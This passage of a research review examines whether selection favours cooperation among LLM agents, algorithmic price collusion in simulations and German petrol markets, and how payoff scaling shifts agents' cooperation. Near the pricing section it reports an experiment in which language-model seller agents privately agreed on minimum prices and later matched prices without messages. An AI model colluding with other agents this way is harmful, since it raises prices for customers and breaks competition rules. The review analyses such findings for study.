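Without a mechanism, GPT-4o earned the least because it often cooperated with partners who defected. Selection removed it, leaving the other language models without the partner they had been exploiting. With repetition, agents that cooperate reliably with each other earn more than agents that keep provoking retaliation, so selection favors the cooperators instead. Payoffs improved most where mixed groups had done badly. In the repeated public goods game, the average payoff rose from 1.17 points to 1.50, which is what full cooperation earns.

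It is less certain which language model wins, because small differences in payoff compound over many steps. If one language model steadily earns 0.05 points more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of about 150 over 1,000 steps. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the six averages lay between 1.70 and 1.82 points, with reported uncertainties of 0.02 to 0.07. Payoffs also depend on the mix of partners. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end. It is more certain that cooperation wins, since several of the language models cooperate well together and would produce similar payoffs if they took over.

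This result still depends on which candidates were included. Replicator dynamics can only change the shares of agents already in the population, so the simulation does not show whether a newly designed exploiter could invade. Two of the six candidates were the same Gemini model with and without reasoning, which gave that model a third of the starting population. Tewolde and colleagues also ranked the agents by deviation ratings, partly because adding a copy of an agent does not change that ranking.

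### Selection among strategies written as code

Selection had much worse results when Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated larger groups. They asked each language model to describe a strategy in words and then translate the description into Python code. The program can play any number of games without further calls to the model, which makes it practical to simulate hundreds of agents. People can also inspect a strategy before using it.

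Some prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and others for one that served the agent itself. The simulated users could copy both the language model and the attitude of a more successful user. Their agents played three games of 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, the group doubles each contribution and divides it equally among all players.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 points in a round if at least half the group contributes.
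- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock, such as a forest, that grows back only if enough of them show restraint.

The paper's two versions use different selection rules. In the February version, which covered six language models, the top 64 agents survived each generation, and the rest copied others in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional random changes. The later version covered three language models and 512 users. Each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy the peer if the peer had earned more. The table shows the total payoff at the end, on a scale from the worst possible total (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent). The later version's figures come from a check with 16 games per generation, which gave nearly the same results as the main setting of four.

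| | Groups of 4, February | Groups of 4, later | Groups of 64, February | Groups of 64, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 20% | 63% | 12% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 52% | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| **Common pool** | 73% | 90% | 5% | 14% |

Large groups did badly in both versions. In the collective risk game they scored 23 per cent, slightly below the 24 per cent that a population of constant defectors would score. Scores can fall below that level because the worst outcome is for 31 of 64 players to contribute, one too few to get the benefit.

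The results for small groups are less consistent, especially in the public goods game. The new selection rule may have contributed to the difference, but Willis and colleagues also changed the language models, the wording of the attitudes, and what players could see. According to the February prompt, everyone could observe each player's past actions, while the later prompt gave only the number of players who had cooperated.

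The February version also reported that newer language models produced worse outcomes than older ones when told to pursue individual gain. This result came from self-play, in which strategies written by a single language model play each other in fixed proportions, so it involved no selection. It concerns how well each language model carries out a selfish instruction, and does not show that competition between users favours newer language models.

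### Why the two studies disagree

In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used, a defector earns exactly 1 point more per round than a cooperator in the same group. Cooperative strategies can spread only if they are in higher-earning groups often enough to make up for this. If half the population is cooperative, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of being entirely cooperative. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion. Willis and colleagues give a similar explanation for why cooperative strategies succeed in the common pool game with small groups.

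Punishment is also harder to target in a large group. In a two-player game, a tit-for-tat player can punish its partner for defecting, but a player who stops contributing to a group of 64 hurts cooperators and defectors alike. *CoopEval* included no group larger than three.

The total return on a contribution is 2 points whether the group has four players or 64, so the contributor gets back half a point in the small group but only 1/32 of a point in the large one. The temptation to defect is therefore nearly twice as strong in the large group. To isolate the effect of group size, an experimenter would have to raise the total return along with the number of players.

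The small groups are a fairer comparison, because a contribution also returned half a point to the contributor in *CoopEval*. Selection led to full cooperation under repetition in *CoopEval*, while cooperation reached 63 per cent in the later version of Willis and colleagues' study. Three other differences could explain the gap. First, the written strategies in Willis and colleagues' study were told which round was the last, and the selfish ones almost always defected in it, whereas agents in *CoopEval* expected an 80 per cent chance that the game would continue. Second, Willis and colleagues mixed deliberately selfish and deliberately cooperative strategies in one population, while Tewolde and colleagues gave every agent in *CoopEval* the same goal. Third, the replicator dynamics in *CoopEval* were deterministic, while simulated users in Willis and colleagues' study sometimes copied a peer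 who had earned less. Neither study tested these differences one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

Together, the two studies support the claim that selection can favour cooperation if agents can direct their responses at particular partners or make binding agreements, and that it tends to favour defection in large anonymous groups without such mechanisms.

### Comparing providers

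In an earlier benchmark from the same group, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies then competed in a Moran process, and cooperative strategies took over more often than aggressive ones in balanced populations.

In May, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer language models. Each population had 12 agents, and all strategies in it came from the same language model. Some populations started with four agents of each attitude, others with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind. In the noisy condition, each action had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive agents, using the standard prompt:

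| | Balanced start | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| **If payoffs made no difference** | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Compared with the starting shares, the figures in the last column show that selection still worked slightly against aggressive strategies, but noise had removed most of the cooperative advantage. Without that comparison, the figures suggest that selection favours aggression. The highest figure in the study, 77 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a different prompt, is only 10 points above the level expected by chance.

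Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider predicts the outcome better than anything else, but the prompt had a similarly large effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to criticise and rewrite its strategies, the rate of aggressive takeovers from a balanced start rose from 2 to 23 per cent. When the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 2 to 24 per cent. Under the standard prompt, the largest difference between two language models from the same start was only 12 percentage points.

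Rankings of providers also change from study to study. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), which used a game where agents can give up resources to benefit others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In the May replication, an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini, was the most cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar finds support for the replication's result in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, where Gemini also looked aggressive and OpenAI's model cooperative. But Gemini defected almost totally in tournament matches so short that defection was the better choice.

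A provider ranking means little unless the game is specified, as the results for GPT-5.4 Mini show. In the later version of Willis and colleagues' study, its selfish strategies did best in large groups and ended with 66 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 79 per cent in the collective risk game. Its aggressive strategies in the May replication almost never cooperated, and its selfish strategies in large groups almost never did so once others began to defect. Constant defection does badly against a single partner who retaliates, which helps cooperative strategies win, but it earns the most in a large anonymous group, where nobody can single out the defector. The same tendency to defect can therefore make a language model look the most cooperative in one study and the most successful defector in another.

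None of the two-player replications played strategies from different language models against each other, so they don't show which provider's agents would drive out the others. A cooperative outcome may also mean only that a language model writes poor aggressive strategies. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones.

### Disposition or coding ability?

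In the original benchmark and the May replication, each provider's own language model translated its strategies into code, so the results depend on the model's coding ability as well as its disposition. If a model's aggressive strategies fail, it may have planned them badly or made mistakes in the code.

To separate the two, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026), a follow-up comparing models from four Chinese developers, used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all the language models' strategies. From a balanced start, aggressive strategies took over in 1 per cent of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four of the six pairwise differences between developers remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The average across the four was 5 per cent, the same as for the Western language models, so on this measure the Chinese developers differed more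 from one another than the Chinese and Western averages did.

A shared translator makes the comparison fairer but may still translate some styles of description less accurately than others. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore had DeepSeek V4 translate a random tenth of the strategies again. The pattern of aggressive takeovers remained, but another main result changed: cooperative strategies were the most frequent winners in 9 of 12 combinations of language model and prompt, up from 6 with the first translator.

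The count is fragile because cooperative and neutral strategies often act alike. With the standard prompt, for all four developers, both kinds cooperated almost all the time with each other and with their own kind. Which of the two takes over is then nearly random and hardly affects how much the final population cooperates. The percentage of aggressive takeovers is a better measure.

### Testing evolutionary predictions

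Selection models also predict that cooperative agents do better if they mostly meet each other. Willis and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of games per generation from four to 16, which makes a cooperative agent less likely to meet only cooperative partners and so should make cooperation less common. The results barely changed. However, agents in random groups have no lasting neighbours, so this doesn't test whether language model agents would form protective clusters on fixed networks. Experiments with people mostly failed to find such clusters.

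In the collective-risk experiment by Huynh and colleagues, most of the language models hardly adjusted their contributions to the level of risk. If a population of such agents contributed more as the risk rose, it would be because some agents had replaced others.

The size of the population affects which agents spread. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes nothing, so the group misses its target of 120. With a 90 per cent risk of losing their remaining units, the contributors keep 2 on average and the free-rider keeps 4. If these six are the whole population, the free-rider has the highest payoff and selection favours it, even though it caused the group to fail. In a population of 30, other groups may consist entirely of players who contribute 20 and keep 20. Their payoff is well above the free-rider's 4, so selection can favour contributors. This explains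 why selection could favour different language models at the two population sizes Huynh and colleagues assumed.

### Do people choose agents this way?

None of these studies measured how people switch between agents. Tewolde and colleagues asked what would happen if users moved to better-performing language models. Willis and colleagues assumed that users tell each other which language model and attitude they use and how much they earned. They call their analysis structural rather than predictive, and in the February version they acknowledge that it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Arnold's complaint that modellers seldom check their assumptions against data applies here too.

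Users may not know the payoffs that are supposed to drive selection. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down when they make too many requests. A user notices the delay but may not know whether their own assistant contributed to it, or whether a neighbour's more restrained assistant would have done better. People also choose an assistant for its price or its writing, and may give little weight to how it behaves in social dilemmas.

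Under the later version's copying rule, a user who meets a peer with the same payoff copies that peer half the time. Real users have little reason to copy someone who is doing no better than they are. Cooperative agents were generally more common when selection was weaker, so the results depend on how closely people follow payoffs.

Switching costs can eliminate a tipping point, such as the one at a quarter in the tit-for-tat example with δ = 0.8. Suppose users in that example switch only if they expect to gain more than 1 point per match. Defectors then switch to tit-for-tat only when more than half the population already plays it. Tit-for-tat players never switch to defection, because defection is never more than 1 point better. Any starting share of tit-for-tat players up to one half therefore stays the same.

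A provider can also change many agents at once. If 10 per cent of agents play tit-for-tat and the rest defect, gradual imitation will eliminate tit-for-tat at δ = 0.8. But if a provider switches another 20 per cent of agents from defection to tit-for-tat in a single update, the share rises to 30 per cent, and the same imitation rule raises it to 100 per cent. To find out whether gradual imitation or bulk updates better describe how real agents change, researchers would need records of when users and providers changed their agents and what the old and new agents earned.

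## Pricing algorithms: from simulated collusion to market evidence

Retail prices come closer to providing such records than most data on AI agents. Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and many shops and petrol stations publish their prices, so economists can look for changes when sellers automate their pricing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that, by 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had done so.

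In economics, collusion means that sellers cooperate to keep prices up. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each seller a reason to keep its price above the competitive level. Without such a scheme, a high price may just be a mistake that a better program would correct by undercutting its rival.

In the simulated market, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 unit to make. If each maximises its own profit in a single round, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.22. If they maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist would, each charges about 1.92 and earns 0.34. But a seller whose rival charges 1.92 can earn 0.41 by charging about 1.66, which leaves the rival with 0.20. The sellers therefore face a social dilemma. The threshold formula for repeated games implies that two grim players can keep the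 monopoly price if the continuation probability is at least about 0.4.

### How Q-learning sets a price

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning algorithm, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The actions were 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. There were 225 possible pairs, so each table had 3,375 entries.

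After each round, the algorithm updates a single entry, the one for the price it has just charged in the situation it was in:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts. The weight given to the next round's profit is δ, which works in the calculation like a continuation probability. Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95. Suppose α is 0.15, the old value is 6.00, the seller earns 0.32 and the best entry for the next situation is 6.20. The new value is then 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

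The algorithm can learn that a price cut can reduce later profit because it takes into account the value of the next situation. A cut might earn 0.41 now but start a price war in which the best entry is only 5.80. With repetition, the entry for the cut moves towards 0.41 + 0.95 × 5.80, or 5.92. The entry for keeping the price up moves towards 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20, or 6.21, so the algorithm keeps the price up even though a cut earns more in the current round.

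Each algorithm usually charged the price with the highest value, but it also had to try other prices to find out what they earned. It began by choosing entirely at random and experimented less over time. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the chance of a random price halved about every 173,000 rounds. The algorithms started with no knowledge of the market and were not told to cooperate.

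Under certain conditions, a single Q-learning algorithm in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best policy. This is not guaranteed when its rival is also learning, because the rival's changing behaviour keeps altering the profit each price earns. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to run the algorithms and then check what they had learned.

### High prices and punished price cuts

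They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed at which experiments faded, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session normally ended once neither algorithm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit. Across all the combinations, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. The table shows how it changed in their main setting when they altered the market:

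| | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| **Two sellers, main setting** | 85% |
| **Three sellers** | 64% |
| **Four sellers** | 56% |
| **One seller enters and leaves at random** | Below 60% |
| **Two sellers, future profits count for much less (δ = 0.35)** | 16% |

The last figure is close to the competitive level, because rounding the competitive price up to the next available price already produces a gain of about 12 per cent. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, also had only small gains. These comparisons suggest that the high prices in the main setting depended on the algorithms' ability to respond to each other. Contrary to the theory, the gain rose slightly again when δ fell below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues think this is because δ also affects how fast the algorithm learns.

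They also tested directly for punishment. Once the algorithms had settled, they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, then let both choose freely. The rival responded by cutting its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival cut to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the algorithm that made it, typically by 3 or 4 per cent.

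After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next round. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment, because a system that was only returning to its long-run prices would not cut them further. In about half of the sessions, each algorithm's strategy was a best response to the other's, and in the rest, the loss from not playing a best response was small. This is good evidence that the algorithms were not just overlooking a profitable price cut.

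But the algorithms had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired them with algorithms from other sessions, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It recovered as the new pairs adapted, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. In one typical setting, the original learning took 850,000 rounds, or about eight years at one round every five minutes. Prices started to rise much earlier, and a company could train its algorithm in a simulation first. However, the new pairs' initially low profit gain shows that such training may not carry over to an unfamiliar rival.

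### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues tested more than the price level because high prices alone do not establish collusion. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning sellers held back output, which raises prices, and they held back even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Punishment cannot deter such sellers, so their high prices probably came from a failure to learn.

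Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, traced high prices to how the algorithms update their estimates of each price's value. They compared standard Q-learning, which updates only the estimate for the price it charged, with an algorithm that also calculates what it would have earned at other prices and updates those estimates too. When the algorithms gave no weight to future profits, standard Q-learning could produce prices close to the monopoly level, while updating all the estimates led to competitive prices.

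Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how this can happen. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report, with a high price as cooperation and a low price as defection. Sellers A and B have no memory, ignore future profits and use a learning rate of 0.1. Both begin with a value of 2.00 for the high price and 1.90 for the low one. In round 1, A happens to experiment with the low price:

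| Round | A's price | B's price | A's values afterwards (high, low) | B's values afterwards (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Low | High | 2.00, 2.01 | 1.80, 1.90 |
| **2** | Low | Low | 2.00, 1.91 | 1.80, 1.81 |
| **3** | High | Low | 1.80, 1.91 | 1.80, 1.93 |
| **4** | Low | Low | 1.80, 1.82 | 1.80, 1.84 |
| **5** | Low | Low | 1.80, 1.74 | 1.80, 1.75 |
| **6** | High | High | 1.82, 1.74 | 1.82, 1.75 |

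A gains from the experiment and B loses, so both soon charge the low price. Each then earns only 1 point, which lowers their estimates of the low price's value. Their estimates for the high price don't change because neither seller is using it. By round 6, both sellers' estimates favor the high price at the same time, so they return to it together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two sets of estimates spontaneous coupling. It leads to cycles in which sellers cooperate most of the time, although neither is threatening the other.

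Now suppose each seller updates both values in every round, using what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. The low price always earns 1 point more, so the difference between the two values moves a tenth of the way towards 1 each round. It starts at −0.10 and reaches +0.01 after one round. From then on, both sellers prefer the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza show more generally that the coupling disappears if an algorithm updates the values of all actions at the same speed.

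A seller can do this only if it can estimate what it would have sold at other prices. Even a rough estimate may make a difference. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker and colleagues report that building simple economic reasoning into the standard algorithm changed its prices significantly.

These results show that a high price is weak evidence of collusion in Harrington's sense, since a small change to the learning rule can eliminate the high price. They do not show that Calvano and colleagues mistook coupling for punishment. The algorithms in that study remembered past prices and valued future profits, and the versions that lacked either ability set nearly competitive prices.

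Other critics also doubt that the apparent punishments were genuine. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) reviews several of their arguments. Abada and Lambin attribute the seemingly collusive prices to a lack of exploration, meaning that the algorithms stopped trying other prices before they had learned enough. Abada and other colleagues found that more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning without colluding.

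Calvano and colleagues found that longer experimentation did not restore competition within the range they tested. The algorithms' profit gains tended to be largest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate was low. If too little exploration causes the lack of competition, the remedy must be much more exploration or a better way of choosing what to try. Random experiments also disturb the rival's learning, so adding more does not always help.

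Epivent and Lambin found that the algorithms start the same kind of price war when a rival raises its price as when it cuts it, sometimes even when they have settled below the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues forced only price cuts, but the one session they mapped in full fits this finding. In that session, from any pair of prices other than the settled one, including higher ones, both algorithms first moved to low prices and then climbed back. The forced cuts were still unprofitable, so the reaction would deter a rival that understood it, but the reaction may not be specific to undercutting.

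### When sellers change prices at different times

Researchers use "asynchronous" in two senses. Asker and colleagues call learning asynchronous when an algorithm updates its value estimate only for the price it charged. Conjeaud and colleagues use the word for sellers that change their prices at different times. An algorithm can be asynchronous in one sense but not the other.

Most simulations assume sellers set their prices simultaneously or take turns. Conjeaud and colleagues instead let each seller change its price at random moments. Whenever one seller changed its price, the other did so at the same moment with probability q. At q = 1 they always changed prices together, and at q = 0 their timing was independent. The market was nearly identical to the one Calvano and colleagues used.

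For sellers without memory, high prices disappeared when q was low. The example above shows why. Cooperation resumed in round 6 because both sellers raised their prices at once. If only A had been able to move, it would have earned nothing, its value for the high price would have dropped to 1.62, and it would have gone back to the low price at the next opportunity.

Among sellers that could react to each other, those that saw only the rival's average price since their own last change needed a high q to collude. At low values, their profits were barely above those of sellers choosing at random. Sellers that saw the rival's current price earned high profits even at q = 0. Conjeaud and colleagues also compared how trained and untrained algorithms reacted to forced price cuts. Sellers that saw current prices had learned a recognisable pattern of punishment and return at every q, while those that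 saw averages showed little of it when q was low.

They ran only ten sessions for each value of q in these two versions, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the difference between the versions is large. They conclude that concern about algorithmic collusion may be exaggerated in markets where sellers change prices independently and cannot easily see what rivals charge.

German petrol stations can change prices whenever they like, but since 2013 they have had to report every change to a public authority in real time. Drivers get the prices through websites, apps and car navigation systems, and a pricing program can read them too. If the simulation is a guide, independent timing should do little to prevent collusion in this market.

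### Margins at German petrol stations

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, changed at stations that adopted it. Their data covered every station in the country from 2016 to 2018 but did not show which ones used the software.

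They therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe the method in a shorter article with the same main title. The researchers measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the clearest break. If at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, as one would expect if the software caused them.

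A station with a good manager might both buy the software and earn more, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The researchers instead used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise or support new technology, which makes adoption more likely at each of its stations for reasons unrelated to the local manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

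The effect was much stronger at stations with local competitors than at those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all of them had adopted pricing algorithms than where none had. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 euro cents per litre where both stations had adopted and did not change where only one had.

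This depends partly on how one identifies adopters. The draft used three kinds of break instead of four, counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and estimated an average margin increase of 9 per cent. The increase in markets where every station adopted is the more dependable result because it was similar in both versions.

A brand that subsidised the software might have changed its pricing policy at the same time, and the method could not separate the two effects. But a general decision to charge more should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, and the draft reported no significant change there. This supports the view that the software weakened competition rather than only helping stations predict demand or costs.

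### Why the margins do not reveal the mechanism

Two further findings resemble the simulation results. After all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, they became more likely to cut prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, as they might if the algorithms needed time to learn.

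The quicker response to price cuts is partly built into the method, because the researchers used response speed to decide which stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The difference between responses to cuts and to rises is more informative. It looks like deterrence, since a station gains little by cutting its price if its competitor follows at once. But a simple rule that matches every cut could produce the same pattern, and Shell introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015.

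Fast reactions can raise prices without collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2020) models sellers who choose algorithms that respond automatically to rivals' prices, where some sellers can change prices more often than others. Competitive equilibrium prices in this model can be higher than when all sellers set prices simultaneously. A slower seller has less reason to cut its price if it knows a faster rival will respond. This could produce higher margins and quick responses to price cuts even if no algorithm has learned to punish them.

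The algorithms the stations used are also unknown. Software companies describe programs that train on past data and keep adjusting to results, and many of these probably use some kind of reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning. But the stations probably didn't use plain Q-learning, because the simulated sellers typically needed several hundred thousand rounds to settle, and a station making a decision every five minutes would complete only about 105,000 in a year. The delay could equally have occurred because station owners took time to trust the software and stop overriding it.

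Many stations may also have bought their software from the same company. Harrington (2024) writes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If competitors share a supplier, its program could use data from all of them to coordinate their prices, without separate algorithms having to learn about each other. Clark and Ershov do not allege this, and state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any software company or petrol brand. They recommend that competition authorities survey which software stations use, which would at least show whether margins rose more where competitors had the same program.

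The petrol study is strong evidence that pricing software can raise margins in a real market, which no simulation could establish. It does not confirm the explanation Calvano and colleagues gave for their simulated prices. Confirming that would require the programs themselves, or records of what they recommended and when people overruled them.

### Language models as sellers

Language model agents can raise prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of play because they start with knowledge of price wars. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the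 market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, and Anthropic describes this behavior as collusion.

The messages are clear evidence that the agents tried to collude. They would also matter most to a competition authority, because authorities have concentrated on explicit communication between competitors, as Clark and Ershov explain. But a seller can agree to a minimum price and then undercut it, so readers also need to know what the agents charged afterwards. Anthropic does not report how far prices exceeded the wholesale price or how many times it ran the game.

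Without the messages, the evidence is much weaker, because matching prices can result from either competition or collusion. Suppose the goods are identical, the wholesale price is 10 and customers buy from the cheapest seller. Prices will match to the penny whether competition drives every seller to about 10.01 or the sellers collude at 15. Sellers can also collude without matching prices. The two algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' main setting settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions, yet their profits were far above the competitive level.

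The agents might match prices without seeing each other's prices, because copies of one language model often make the same choice in the same situation. Hiding the listings board in some runs would show how much of the matching depends on it.

Varying the number of sellers offers another test. If n sellers of identical goods share a monopoly profit M equally, each earns M/n a round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of M for one round, then earns nothing if the others respond by competing. By the usual threshold formula, the high price is an equilibrium only if δ is at least (M − M/n)/M, or 1 − 1/n, which is 67 per cent with three sellers and 87.5 per cent with eight. Collusion that relies on the threat of a price war should therefore be harder with more sellers. Anthropic does not report results separately by number of agents, but an experimenter could choose a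 δ between these two values and see whether prices fall as the group grows. If eight agents kept prices as high as three did, they would probably be following a habit or a shared idea of a fair price.

The most direct test of collusion is the one Calvano and colleagues used. The experimenter lets the agents' prices settle well above the competitive level, forces one agent to charge a lower price for a single round, and then lets it choose freely again. If the others cut their prices for long enough to make the undercutting unprofitable and then raise them again, that is good evidence of collusion in Harrington's sense. If they follow the cut and keep their prices low, the high price was fragile. If they don't respond, the first agent could have earned more by undercutting all along, and the high price looks more like a mistake. The experimenter should also force a price rise in some runs,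 to check whether the agents punish undercutting specifically or start a price war after any surprise.

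## How far measured cooperation depends on the set-up

A forced price cut tests whether agents respond to something that affects their profits. Researchers can also make payoff-preserving changes, which alter a game's wording, language, format or unit but not its incentives. These changes should not affect how agents play, so if an agent's cooperation rate shifts after one, the rate reflects more than how the agent weighs the incentives.

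### The same game in other units

Suppose every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report is ten times as large. Defecting then earns 30 points against a cooperator and 10 against a defector, while cooperating earns 20 and 0. Defection still dominates, and the threshold for two grim players, (30 − 20)/(30 − 10), is still 1/2. Any positive factor cancels out in the same way, so standard theory predicts that agents will play exactly as before.

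This prediction assumes that the payoffs cover everything the agent cares about. An agent might also value cooperating for its own sake, at 2 points whatever the stakes. In a single round with the original payoffs, it gives up 1 point by cooperating, so it cooperates. With payoffs ten times as large, it would give up 10 points, so it defects. A fixed liking for cooperation should therefore make an agent less cooperative as the stakes rise.

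*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested the prediction with five commercial language models. Two copies of the same language model played the suspects in a criminal interrogation for ten rounds, and the prompt announced the number of rounds. The numbers were penalties, and the English prompt told each agent to keep its total low:

| | Other picks B | Other picks A |
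|---|---|---|
| **Option B (cooperate)** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Option A (defect)** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

The experimenters multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in five languages. One line of the prompt gave the agent a persona, either cooperative or selfish. The language models played 10,000 games in all. In the table below, the persona effect is the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" agents minus that of the "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

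| | Lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales | Persona effect, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% and 45% | −22 | +21 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% and 68% | −14 | +2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% and 87% | −46 | +22 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% and 49% | −91 | −68 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% and 91% | −44 | −30 |

The size of the penalties affected all five language models by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew. A fixed preference for cooperation can't explain either result, because it would have made the models cooperate less as the penalties grew. Qwen did become slightly less cooperative.

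Most of the change came at or below the original scale. The five language models showed no common pattern as penalties rose from their original size to a thousand times that. Kundu and colleagues tried no smaller payoffs, which may be why they found that making payoffs 3 or 10 times as large made little difference. People also react to stakes, but usually modestly and mainly when the sums are large compared with their income. Within a given game, their reactions usually go in the same direction.

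Averaging over the language models hides much of this variation, because some became more cooperative where others became less so. The average cooperation rate varied by only 15 points across the ten scales, compared with 64 points for Grok. The rate is also weak evidence of reciprocity. In all five language models, an agent's next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's.

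The size of the payoffs can affect simulated selection. Under replicator dynamics, larger payoffs only speed up the same process. In a small population where agents sometimes copy a less successful peer, larger payoffs make such mistakes rarer, which strengthens selection. In the study's simulation of such a population, constant defectors took over as the payoffs grew, while the language models on average moved away from constant defection.

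### Selfish agents that cooperate

At the two smallest scaling factors, where no penalty was above 1, all five language models cooperated more when told to be selfish. At larger scaling factors, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when told to be selfish, as expected, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more.

One possible explanation is that agents misread the penalty table and treat the penalties as points to be won. Option B then looks like the selfish choice, because it earns 10 rather than 6 if the other player picks A, and 2 rather than 0 if the other picks B. Option A looks like the cooperative choice, because each player gets 6 if both pick A but only 2 if both pick B. The misread game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the two actions swapped. If agents misread the table this way and followed their personas perfectly, the results would show selfish agents cooperating and cooperative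 agents defecting.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts could lead agents to make this mistake, because they list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. Misreading in these two languages can't explain the whole effect, though. If Qwen had swapped the actions completely in Arabic and Chinese and ignored its persona in the other three languages, its persona effect would average −40, far from the −91 at the smallest scales. In Claude and Gemini, misreading would also have to depend on the size of the numbers. The experimenters checked that the recorded scores matched the intended game, but they point out that this doesn't show the language models understood it. Asking each agent which outcome it would prefer would test for misreading directly, much as Fontana and colleagues quizzed their agents about the rules.

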